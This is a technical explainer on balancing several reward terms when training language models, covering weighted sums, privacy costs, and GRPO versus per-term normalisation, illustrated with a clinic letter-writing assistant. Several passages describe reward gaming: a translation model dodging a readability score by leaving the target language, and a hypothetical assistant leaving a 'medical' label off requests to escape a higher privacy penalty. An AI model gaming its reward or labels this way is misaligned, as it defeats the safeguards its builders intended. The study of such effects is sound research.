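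Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds well beyond the toy case. They study processes that run indefinitely, with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. Policies may be random but must depend only on the current state. The set of expected returns from such policies is convex, so every point on the Pareto front is optimal for some choice of non-negative weights. They write that researchers had thought for more than a decade that the set had an irregular shape.

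The result also follows from older theory. A policy's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with early visits counting more because of the discount. These frequencies must satisfy linear balance equations, since a policy can't leave a state more often than it arrives there. Because the equations are linear, any blend of two valid sets of frequencies is also valid. Returns are weighted sums of the frequencies, so they blend in the same proportions.

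Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that language models are a hard case because the path from a model's parameters to its scores is highly non-linear. That can make training difficult, but it doesn't make the front non-convex. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, work through a problem that is non-convex when written in terms of the policy but convex when written in terms of frequencies, with the same outcomes in both versions. The common claim therefore holds when the system has to pick one option outright, but fails when the system can randomise freely and only averages matter.

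Averages alone don't settle what the clinic should do, though. B leaks a fifth of every patient's private items, while the mixture leaks none for 60% of patients and half for the other 40%. If harm grows faster than the number of items leaked, which seems likely when leaked facts can be combined, the mixture could easily do more damage than B despite its better averages. It may also be unfair to the 40%. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. A policy that keeps count could avoid the coin flip by using A for three patients in every five and C for the other two, but those two would be no better off.

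### What training finds in practice

Training with a weight that makes a policy optimal won't necessarily find that policy. At w = 0.6, A, C and every mixture of the two score 0.60, so the reward doesn't favour the 60:40 mixture over any other. At every other weight, either A or C alone scores highest. Roijers and colleagues explain that when the objectives are summed into one reward, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random, so nothing pushes training towards a mixture.

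Lu, Herman and Yu show the same thing in an example with two states and two actions in each. From the first state, the four deterministic policies have returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5) on the two objectives. Let v be the weight on the first objective and 1 − v the weight on the second. The policy with returns (4, 8.5) has the highest weighted sum when v is below 1/6, the one with (6.5, 8) when v is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the one with (12.5, 2) when v is above 1/2. Like B, the policy with returns (10, 2.5) never has the highest sum. Reaching a trade-off between those of the three winning policies requires a randomized policy and a weight of exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and with even a slight error in the weight, training produces one of the three instead.

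Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is a strength α times the entropy of the policy's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. It rounds off the corners of the front, so each weight has one best outcome, and that outcome shifts gradually as the weight changes. On four simulated walking and running robots, an algorithm using this bonus scored consistently better than earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between random seeds. But the bonus distorts the original problem. On one robot, the largest α they tried, 0.8, made learning fast and steady but lowered the final performance.

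Language model training usually has something similar built in, namely the penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Jiang and colleagues show that with such a penalty each weight gives exactly one best policy. That policy is Pareto-optimal once the penalty counts as part of each objective, and it changes smoothly with the weight. When there is just one choice to make, the best policy has a simple form:

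probability of y = (reference probability of y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose A, B or C. With β = 0.1, raising w from 0.55 to 0.65 lowers the probability of C from 40% to 31%. With β = 0.01 it falls from 90% to 7%, and with no penalty it falls from 100% to 0%. B has a probability of about 28% or 29% when β = 0.1, but it is never the most likely choice, because its reward is never the highest. A reference model that already strongly favoured B could make it the most likely choice, but that would be due to the reference model and not the weights. What a patient gets would also still depend on chance.

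The choice of weights matters more when the penalty is weak. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that as the penalty shrinks, the policy concentrates on the response that scores best under the training weights. If other weights favour a different response, the policy does worse under them than a system that generates several candidates and applies the weights afterwards. For example, an assistant trained at w = 0.5 will mostly choose C. If the managers later decide that w should have been 0.7, C scores 0.55, while A would have scored 0.60.

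The convexity proof also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities freely in every state, which a neural network with too few parameters can't do. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied this limit in a simpler setting, a two-layer linear network that predicts several quantities from the same input and is trained to minimise a weighted sum of the errors. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once. With fewer units, the tasks compete. In the two extreme cases they analysed, with either one hidden unit or k−1 units for k tasks, the attainable results lie on 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. A well-balanced solution can lie in a valley where several surfaces meet, which no choice of weights will reach.

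They tested this on data from a robot arm, using three tasks and a network with a single hidden unit. They fitted 100,000 models with random task weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest, and left a gap in the middle. Two specialised algorithms found balanced solutions in that gap. Choosing at random between two networks would also close it, for the same reason that mixing A and C does.

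It's hard to say how much this matters for a language model. The theorem covers small linear networks and prediction errors, and a model with billions of parameters may have ample capacity for four reward terms. Hu, Xian and colleagues also cite several experiments in which carefully tuned weighted sums matched or beat the specialised algorithms on modern networks, and say that theory doesn't yet explain these results.

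A last obstacle is that summing can shrink the learning signal. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Lu, Herman and Yu's theorem the strongest theoretical defence of weighted sums, but adds that summing too early loses information. If an action has an advantage of +1 on one aim and −1 on another, equal weights give a total of zero and the policy learns nothing from it. In simulated control tasks, this cancellation removed up to 50–65% of the total advantage. Some of the cancellation is correct, because at the chosen weights the action is no better than average. The paper's objection is that PPO applies its clipping rule only to the small total, which doesn't distinguish a real zero from two large effects that cancel. The proposed algorithm clips each aim separately, then adds the weighted results. On a simulated humanoid, going back to early summing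 cut the hypervolume, a measure of how much of the outcome space a set of policies dominates, by about 60%.

### When adding is justified

Even if training worked perfectly, a weighted sum would suit only some preferences. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the classic condition, additive independence, in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It holds when a person's choice between gambles depends only on the probability of each result on each aim taken separately, not on which results occur together. The person's utility is then a sum of separate functions, one for each aim. A plain weighted sum of scores also requires those functions to be linear.

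A choice between two coin flips tests the condition. In the first, a patient gets either a good letter and no leak, or a bad letter and a large leak. In the second, the patient gets either a good letter and a large leak, or a bad letter and no leak. Both flips give an even chance of a good letter and an even chance of a large leak, so a weighted sum of the two scores rates them equally. A manager who thinks it especially bad for the same patient to get both a bad letter and a leak will prefer the second flip, and the weighted sum can't represent that preference.

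Privacy breaks the condition more seriously, because facts that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Say that of the clinic's 1,000 patients, twenty are teachers, thirty live in a certain village, and only one belongs to both groups. Someone who knows only that a patient is a teacher has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing who it is, and someone who knows only the village has a 1 in 30 chance. But someone who knows both facts can identify the patient with certainty.

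An assistant that leaks both facts about this patient half the time and neither fact the other half leaks one fact on average. So does an assistant that always leaks exactly one, chosen by a coin flip. With a penalty per fact, both assistants therefore receive the same average penalty, but an outsider identifies the patient about 50% of the time with the first and about 4% of the time with the second.

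Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, treat this as a basic property of personal data. Learning a searcher's gender halves the number of people it could be. This hardly matters if there were a billion candidates, but it gives the person away if there were two. Their term for such a cost is supermodular: a new fact costs at least as much when more is already known. In symbols, if the set of facts 𝒜 is contained in a larger set ℬ, and v is a fact in neither, then

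C(𝒜 and v) − C(𝒜) ≤ C(ℬ and v) − C(ℬ)

Scores for the individual facts can't simply be added together, but builders can avoid this problem by scoring the whole set at once, for instance by the chance that an outsider could identify the patient. That chance can then be a single term in the reward, and adding it to satisfaction may be reasonable. Additive independence therefore depends partly on how the builders define the terms.

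### A measured price for privacy

Krause and Horvitz went on to estimate an exchange rate from data. Their question was which facts about a user a web search engine should use to personalise its results. They scored each set of facts 𝒜 by

F(𝒜) = U(𝒜) − λ·C(𝒜)

where U is the benefit to search, C is the privacy cost and λ is the weight.

They measured the benefit in bits, as the reduction in uncertainty about which page the user will visit. One bit corresponds to halving the number of equally likely pages. The cost had two parts: the chance that an adversary who knows the facts would correctly guess the user's identity, and a rating of how sensitive people find each fact. They estimated the benefit and the chance of identification from the search logs of 9,523 volunteers, who made 247,684 queries over 14 months. From these they derived 31 coarse facts, such as age group, region, and whether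 the user had visited a sports page. The sensitivity ratings came from 1,451 responses to a survey distributed within Microsoft.

The benefit showed diminishing returns. When they added facts in order of usefulness and ignored privacy, the benefit levelled off at about 1.92 bits after fourteen facts. The loss of privacy rose slowly at first and then faster. They searched for the best set of facts at many values of λ and plotted the benefit against the loss of privacy. The curve had a sharp bend, or knee, for λ between 1 and 10, where the search engine gets nearly all the benefit with very little loss of privacy.

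A weighted sum works much better with this shape than with the clinic's three options. When benefits flatten out and costs rise faster and faster, the curve bulges outwards, so moderate weights select moderate compromises. The clinic's options put a dent in the curve because C gets more satisfaction per unit of leakage than B does. The plot couldn't have shown a dent anyway, because a search over λ finds only sets that are best, or nearly best, for some λ.

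To choose one λ, Krause and Horvitz used sensitivity to compare privacy loss with search improvement. In the survey, they asked people how sensitive they would find sharing their location at different levels of detail, such as region, city or postcode, and how much better search would have to get before they shared information of a given sensitivity. They converted these answers into bits, counting a doubling of search performance as one bit. They then used the logs to measure how much each level of location detail raised the chance of identification. Aligning the curves from the survey and the logs gave λ ≈ 5.12, which is inside the knee.

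At that rate, facts that raise the chance of identification by ten percentage points have to add at least 0.51 bits of benefit. Certain identification would carry a penalty of 5.12 bits, far more than all the personalisation in the study could provide. The best set the algorithm found had seven facts, including age group, whether the user searches every day and whether the query is a repeat. It gave about 1.4 bits of benefit and scored 0.83. Using all the demographic facts scored 0.3, and using all the topics a user had looked at scored −1.73, because a full list of interests often identifies a person.

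The study shows that builders can estimate a privacy weight instead of guessing it. The estimate itself is less trustworthy, because it relies on what people said they would accept in a low-risk case, where the search engine uses the information for one query and then discards it. It is also a median, so it is too low for many users.

### Setting the weights

Most builders rely on trial and error rather than go to that much trouble. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) made this process more systematic for spoken assistants that help people find hotels, restaurants, televisions or laptops. The usual reward was 20 points for a successful conversation minus 1 point per turn, so a success was worth 20 turns. If that figure is too high, the system may irritate people with repeated questions,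 and if it's too low, the system suggests something before it has found out what the user wants.

They trained a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so they didn't have to train a new one for every candidate weight. For each of 3,000 simulated conversations, they drew new weights at random. They then tested the policy at nine settings and plotted success and conversation length against the weight. In every domain, success rose with its weight, then plateaued. They picked a point near the edge of the plateau by hand and trained an ordinary policy with those weights.

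| Domain | Success before | Success after | Turns before | Turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The chosen value of a success ranged from 14 to 47 turns across domains, so weights that suit one domain may not suit another. For televisions and San Francisco hotels, success improved without lengthening conversations. For laptops, success rose by ten points but conversations took about one more turn, and whether that is an improvement depends on how patient the users are. Results for Cambridge restaurants got worse because the shared policy misrepresented the trade-off there. Separate policies trained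 at each weight, which took 9,000 conversations per domain, would have led to a different choice. All the users in these experiments were simulated.

A search over weights can also waste many training runs. For the clinic, training at each w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would take eleven runs. Six would produce C, four would produce A and one would be a tie. Jiang and colleagues show that evenly spaced weights generally give unevenly spaced results, even on a smooth front. Their method estimates how fast the outcome changes with the weight and then picks weights that spread the results evenly.

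Sometimes the weights have little effect. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with GRPO and rewarded accuracy, brevity and clarity. Average accuracy was 83.2% when the weight on accuracy was 0.5, 83.2% when it was 0.334 and 83.7% when it was 0.25. The aims may hardly conflict on this task, or the scale and normalisation of the scores may have changed each weight's actual influence.

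Builders can also ask people for the exchange rate directly, but the question needs to state the size of each change. "How much more important is privacy than satisfaction?" has no definite answer because it omits those sizes. Builders could instead ask managers whether they would rather cut leakage from 0.50 to 0 or raise satisfaction from 0.60 to 0.90. If the managers value the two changes equally, then 0.50w = 0.30 and w = 0.6. If they value the privacy change twice as much, w = 1.2. If leakage had ranged only from 0 to 0.05, the same answer of "twice as much" would have meant w = 12.

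Builders can instead ask people to choose between finished results, and each choice narrows the range of possible weights. If a manager prefers A to C, w must be at least 0.6. No weight fits a manager who prefers B to both, because B over A requires w below 0.5 and B over C requires w above 0.67. A careful builder would take this as a sign that the weighted sum is the wrong model, but a program that fits weights to choices automatically might not flag the problem. Unless the weights are constrained to have sensible signs, the program can fit the manager's choices perfectly with a weight of −1 on satisfaction and a bonus of 0.6 per unit of leakage, which gives B a score of −0.58 and both A and C a score of −0.60. Training a system on that reward would reward it for making users unhappy and leaking data.

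Small errors in a learned score can cause similar trouble. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies systems that learn several objectives from people's preferences and combine them with weights. An imperfect learned score is partly a mixture of the true objectives. The resulting policy is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal if every true objective still has a positive weight when the combined reward is rewritten in terms of the true objectives. Suppose the learned satisfaction score is satisfaction + 0.1·leakage, because people like letters full of personal detail. With a leakage penalty of 0.05, the combined reward is satisfaction + 0.05·leakage, and the assistant earns more by leaking more. With a penalty of 0.6, the same error only lowers the effective penalty to 0.5. The danger is therefore greatest when a weight is close to zero.

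## How the scale of each term changes its weight

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the score it multiplies. In the clinic example, leakage is a fraction of the patient's private items, and the assistant switches from option C to option A at w = 0.6. Suppose the patient has ten private items and the builders decide to count leaked items instead. Option C's leakage score is now 5 instead of 0.5, so the switch comes at w = 0.30/5 = 0.06. Only the units have changed, but a builder who copies the old weight of 0.6 into the new formula penalizes each leak ten times as heavily.

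Mismatched ranges are common because the scores are measured in different ways. In one set-up that Liu and colleagues tested, a model learning to use software tools is scored from −3 to 3 on whether it makes the right calls and either 0 or 1 on whether it uses the right format. Both weights are 1, but the first score can move the total six times as far as the second. Rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 would remove that mismatch, but the scores could still differ in influence, because a score that can range from 0 to 1 may hardly vary in practice.

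### The effective weight

Under GRPO, a term affects training only through its differences within the group. Call the standard deviation of term k in the group σₖ, and that of the combined reward σ_total. With weights wₖ (negative for penalties), response i has the advantage

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ·(rₖᵢ − meanₖ) / σ_total

To compare the terms fairly, measure each one in units of its own spread, as zₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − meanₖ)/σₖ. Then

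Aᵢ = Σₖ (wₖ·σₖ/σ_total)·zₖᵢ

The factor in brackets is the term's effective weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* while studying limits on behaviour. Suppose that, among the responses to one prompt, satisfaction has a spread of 0.12 and leakage 0.02, and the two are uncorrelated. If both weights have size 1, σ_total is about 0.122, and the effective weights are 0.99 for satisfaction and 0.16 for leakage. Satisfaction therefore has about six times the effective weight of leakage, although the chosen weights are equal in size.

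Dividing by σ_total doesn't affect the six-to-one ratio, because every term and every response in the group has the same denominator. It does change how strongly one prompt's group counts relative to another's. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on how the terms move together. Terms that rise together increase σ_total and shrink all the advantages, while terms that conflict reduce σ_total and enlarge them. A term on a large scale can swamp this effect. In the paper's example with three rewards, the variance of one reward makes up 91% of the total variance. *CorrGRPO* replaces the denominator with one based on correlations, which don't depend on scale, and leaves the builders' relative weights unchanged.

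When only one term varies, σ_total equals |wₖ|σₖ. Dividing by σ_total then cancels the weight, so the term has full influence however small its weight is.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes this problem in agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. An agent earned 10 for finishing the task and a small bonus for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, most of the remaining variation in reward came from the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation made the advantages about equally large whether the bonus coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, and all three agents ended up finishing at most 1% of their tasks. When Wang removed the division, the agent did about as well as one trained without the bonus.

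The clinic's cost term could behave the same way. Favouring the cheapest letter does no harm when all the letters in a group are equally good, but when they all fail, training still favours the cheapest one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds that dividing by a small spread also magnifies random error in the update.

### Normalising each term separately

Unequal spreads can distort the weights, and one remedy is to equalise the spreads before adding the terms. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) does this by computing each term's z-score within the group and adding the z-scores. The paper shows that when terms are uncorrelated and groups are large, GRPO's advantage correlates with each term in proportion to that term's spread. With two rewards whose spreads are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. When each reward is normalised separately, both are 0.71.

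GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, adds weights and a final rescaling. For each prompt, the trainer normalises every term within the group of responses:

Aₖᵢ = (rₖᵢ − meanₖ) / σₖ

It then adds the results with the builders' weights:

Aᵢ = w₁·A₁ᵢ + … + w_K·A_Kᵢ

Finally, it subtracts the average of these sums over the whole batch (all the responses to all the prompts in the update) and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as builders add terms. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

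Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference from GRPO with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. In one case, the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In the other, the first again earns neither and the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
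| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

(The values aren't −1 and 1 because the standard deviation used here divides by one less than the group size.) GRPO reinforces a response equally whether it earns one reward or both, whereas GDPO reinforces it twice as strongly if it earns both.

Another example from Liu and colleagues doesn't work. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but the two sets are opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the totals match.

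Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple prove more generally in *BalCapRL* (2026) that summing scores before normalising them discards information. They train models to write image captions and score each caption for correctness, completeness and language. If the trainer sums these scores before normalising, and the other captions in the group stay the same, a caption's advantage depends only on its total score. A correct but incomplete caption then gets the same advantage as a complete but less correct one if their totals match. Normalising each score separately can give the two captions different advantages.

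The proof is sound, but a weighted sum is supposed to treat some different outcomes as equal, so such ties aren't always a fault. At w = 0.6, options A and C both score 0.60, and builders whose priorities match that weight consider them equally good. Separate normalisation also reduces each response to one number, so it too produces ties between different combinations of scores.

### Results in training

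The strongest evidence for separate normalisation comes from a translation experiment. Ichihara and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60 because the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. With separate normalisation, readability rose less, to 0.69, but accuracy also rose slightly, to 0.66. A model judge preferred these translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

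Much of that gain came from limiting the damage done by a faulty readability score. In the English-to-Chinese version, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO, which normalises each score separately. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language to the readability score, those rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%. The judge's preference rates were then nearly equal, at 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

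Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on the tool-using task. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 examples, with four responses per question, and averaged five runs. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 30.18% with GRPO and 32.81% with GDPO, and the share of answers in the right format was 76.33% with GRPO and 80.66% with GDPO. The differences were smaller for the model with three billion parameters, where accuracy was 39.20% with GRPO and 40.87% with GDPO, and correct format was 81.64% with GRPO and 82.23% with GDPO.

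On the smaller model, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.26% accuracy, but none of the answers had the right format. This is probably because the division helps the weaker term when the stronger one is tied. If all four responses make equally good calls, only the format score varies, and the division scales its differences up to a standard deviation of one.

In the mathematics experiments, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems:

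| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but with either method the models were less accurate than before training, when they could write at length. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, so Liu and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" is slightly overstated.

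The coding experiments rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for passing tests and for short, fully correct answers. GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks, by between 1.1 and 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward added for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly the same pass rates, but GDPO did better on length and bugs. On one benchmark, for example, overlong answers fell from 14.7% to 10.6% and bugs from 30.0% to 28.0%.

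Ye and colleagues found a much larger effect in captioning. On a test of correctness and completeness, training with separate normalisation raised their model's score from 43.3 to 52.0, while training on the summed reward lowered it from 43.3 to 38.0.

Other groups' comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues trained four coding models with seven reward terms. Average pass rates under GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points for three models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. Girgis and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. When trained with GDPO, it wrote very short answers and got 76.8% right. Their own method, which sets a target for correctness, reached 88.7% with answers twice as long. Both groups were promoting competing methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of post-training, reports four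 failed attempts at this kind of normalisation and attributes them to a diluted correctness signal. But one of those runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures provide little evidence about the principle.

A driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues is more informative because it also varies the weights. With equal weights, a model scored 0.445 on real road scenes when they summed the terms before normalising, and 0.490 when they normalised each term separately. Putting most of the weight on staying within the drivable area, where the original model was weakest, raised the scores to 0.463 and 0.623 respectively. Changing the weights therefore had a much larger effect once the terms were on a common scale. All four scores were below the 0.651 that the model scored before reinforcement learning.

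### When one term is easier than another

Reward terms with equal spreads can still differ in how easy they are to learn. In the mathematics experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of its 500 training steps, under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. Shortening an answer is easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learned to shorten its answers first.

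Liu and colleagues tried to correct this in the seven-billion-parameter model by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. This is probably because the model can meet the length limit almost every time, so a somewhat lower weight still rewards it for doing so.

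They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, a simple case of a gate. The results on AIME, with both weights at 1, were:

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With both the condition and GDPO, the model became more accurate than it was before training (55.4%) and still kept most answers short. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the number of answers that ran over the limit. For the clinic, the equivalent would be to reward low leakage or low cost only when the letter serves its purpose.

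### Rare violations

Privacy and compliance terms can also lose their effect because a reasonably good assistant seldom breaks the rules. If it breaks them in 1% of responses and the trainer samples eight responses per prompt, about 92% of groups (0.99⁸) will contain no violations. In those groups, the violations term contributes nothing to the advantages under either GRPO or GDPO. Satisfaction still varies, so training keeps rewarding it with nothing to offset it. Larger groups help, but slowly. At the same violation rate, 85% of groups of sixteen and 53% of groups of sixty-four would contain no violations.

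Nearly all the other groups of eight contain exactly one violation. The average violations score is then 1/8 and the standard deviation 0.33. After separate normalisation, the offending response gets −2.65 on this term and each of the other seven gets 0.38. More generally, if k of the G responses break the rule, each offender gets

−√((G − k)/k)

The penalty for a violation is therefore 2.65 if one response in eight commits it, 1 if half do, and 0.38 if seven do. When nearly every response to a prompt leaks, each leak gets the smallest penalty, although the one response that doesn't leak gets a large bonus.

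*TRiMS* (2026) describes the same magnification for rare successes and warns that it makes training unstable. It proposes dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. For a rare violation whose term is normalised separately, that would increase the magnification. If 1% of responses in the batch break the rule, the standard deviation is only about 0.10, so the penalty would rise from 2.65 to 8.8.

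Normalising each term separately also removes the effect of severity when only one response in the group commits a violation. If satisfaction has a spread of 0.12 in the group and both terms have a weight of 1, the violation offsets 0.36 of satisfaction whether its severity score is 1 or 0.05. Under the plain sum, the grave violation would offset 1.00 and the minor one 0.05, so the minor one now counts about seven times as much as the builders intended and the grave one about a third as much. At least in groups where only one response leaks, training penalises sending one phone number as heavily as sending a whole medical record.

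Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried replacing z-scores with ranks in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*. They train an assistant to talk with simulated dementia patients, and many of its responses have tied scores. With z-scores, a single unusual response can shift the group's average and give all the tied ones an unearned positive or negative advantage. Their ranks run from −1 to 1. If one of eight responses contains a violation, the violating response gets −1 and the others get 0.14. These values are smaller than the z-scores would be, but in the same proportions.

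After training with GRPO, 11.5% of test conversations contained a serious safety violation, compared with 7.6% after GDPO. Using ranks in GDPO lowered the rate only to 7.4%. Keeping safety out of the sum, by giving any conversation with a violation a fixed negative advantage, lowered it to 2.8%. Caregiving quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72, but the full method, which adds ranks and feedback on each turn, reached 0.82 with violations in 2.1% of conversations. For rare and serious harms, the choice of normalisation seems to matter less than whether other terms can offset the harm.

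### Is separate normalisation neutral?

Ichihara and colleagues present separate normalisation as a way to give every reward an even influence without tuning scales by hand. It does solve the problem of units, because the z-scores are the same whether the builders record the number of leaked items or the fraction leaked. Their choice of unit therefore can't accidentally multiply the weight of privacy by ten.

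But the price still exists, and the responses in the group now help to set it. If satisfaction has weight 1 and leakage has weight w, the amount of satisfaction that offsets one unit of leakage is

w·σ_satisfaction / σ_leakage

In a group with one response of each kind, A, B and C, satisfaction has a spread of 0.125 and leakage has a spread of 0.205. Setting w = 1 therefore gives leakage an effective weight of 0.125/0.205 = 0.61, just above the point where A and C tie. Before the batch step, A's advantage is 0.07 and C's is 0.04. Under the plain sum with w = 1, A would score 0.60 and C would score 0.40.

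On another prompt, the responses might differ just as much in satisfaction but leak only a tenth as much. The penalty for the same leaked item would then be 6.1, ten times as large, because the alternatives leaked less. The penalty also drifts as training reduces the spread of leakage, so the weights change in ways nobody planned.

Giving each reward equal influence is also a choice about priorities. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when one aim matters more, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable. A judge whose scores differ only by random error gets as much influence as an accurate one. In an experiment with conflicting rewards, they scored a Qwen model on answer quality and on how closely the length of its answers matched a reference. With equal influence, the model barely changed, with quality going from 5.55 to 5.51 and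 the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised quality to 5.81 and let the length score fall to 0.36, which some builders would prefer.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, in which they estimated each score's mean and spread once, on earlier data, and kept those values fixed during training. This worked almost as well as normalising within each group, and the model didn't exploit the readability score. They take this to mean that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising group by group. Fixed scaling trades the scores off at the same rate for every prompt, but they warn that the statistics vary between datasets and that values poorly matched to the dataset can make learning unstable.

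The standard deviation is a poor basis for scaling a penalty on rare violations, even when it is held fixed. It is about 0.10 at a violation rate of 1% and about 0.03 at 0.1%, so dividing by it would roughly triple the penalty just because violations were rarer. Builders would do better to scale the penalty by how much harm a violation does, then log its effective weight during training to check whether it has any influence.

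## Weights that change during training

Normalising each term separately causes unintended drift in how the reward trades one term against another. Some builders deliberately change the weights during training, which they call dynamic scaling or dynamic weighting. These names cover two practices with quite different effects.

In one, the weight depends on the situation. The clinic might weight leakage at 0.8 for requests that involve medical records and at 0.4 for a question about parking. If the three options had the same scores in both cases, A would win for the medical request and C for the parking question. This is still one fixed reward, because the rule that sets the weight never changes and a given response to a given request gets the same reward throughout training. The builders could get the same result with a single weight of 0.4 if they counted each leaked medical item as two ordinary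 ones.

*ALPINE* (2025) uses a reward of this kind for devices that collect data for a shared service. The system chooses a privacy budget ε, the quantity that sets the strength of differential privacy, and earns

R(ε) = α·S(s)·U(ε) − β·P(s)·V(ε) − E

U is how useful the data are, V is the privacy loss and E is the energy use, which is constant. α and β are fixed, while S(s) and P(s) adjust the two weights to the current state s. Builders who adjust weights this way need to make sure that the system can't set its own weight. If the clinic's higher weight applied only after the assistant had labelled a request as medical, training could reward the assistant for leaving the label off.

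The weight can also depend on how training is going, so the same response to the same request can earn one reward at step 100 and another at step 500. Training then no longer maximises a single fixed reward, and the final policy reflects a series of trade-offs between the objectives that may not have been checked by anyone.

There can still be good reasons to change weights during training. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains therapy chatbots with GRPO, using a reward that adds up skill scores and subtracts a safety penalty. Penalty weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable early on, while a weight of 0 raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43. *TherapyGym* used a fixed weight of 0.1. A schedule that started low and rose later might have allowed a heavier penalty by the end, but *TherapyGym* didn't test one.

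### Rules that follow progress

Most published rules respond to the fact that models learn some terms faster than others. Rate-of-progress weighting compares each term's latest score with the one before it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, adapted it from research on training one network for several tasks. For K terms, the weight of term k is

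h_k = previous score ÷ latest score

w_k = K·e^(h_k/τ) / (e^(h₁/τ) + … + e^(h_K/τ))

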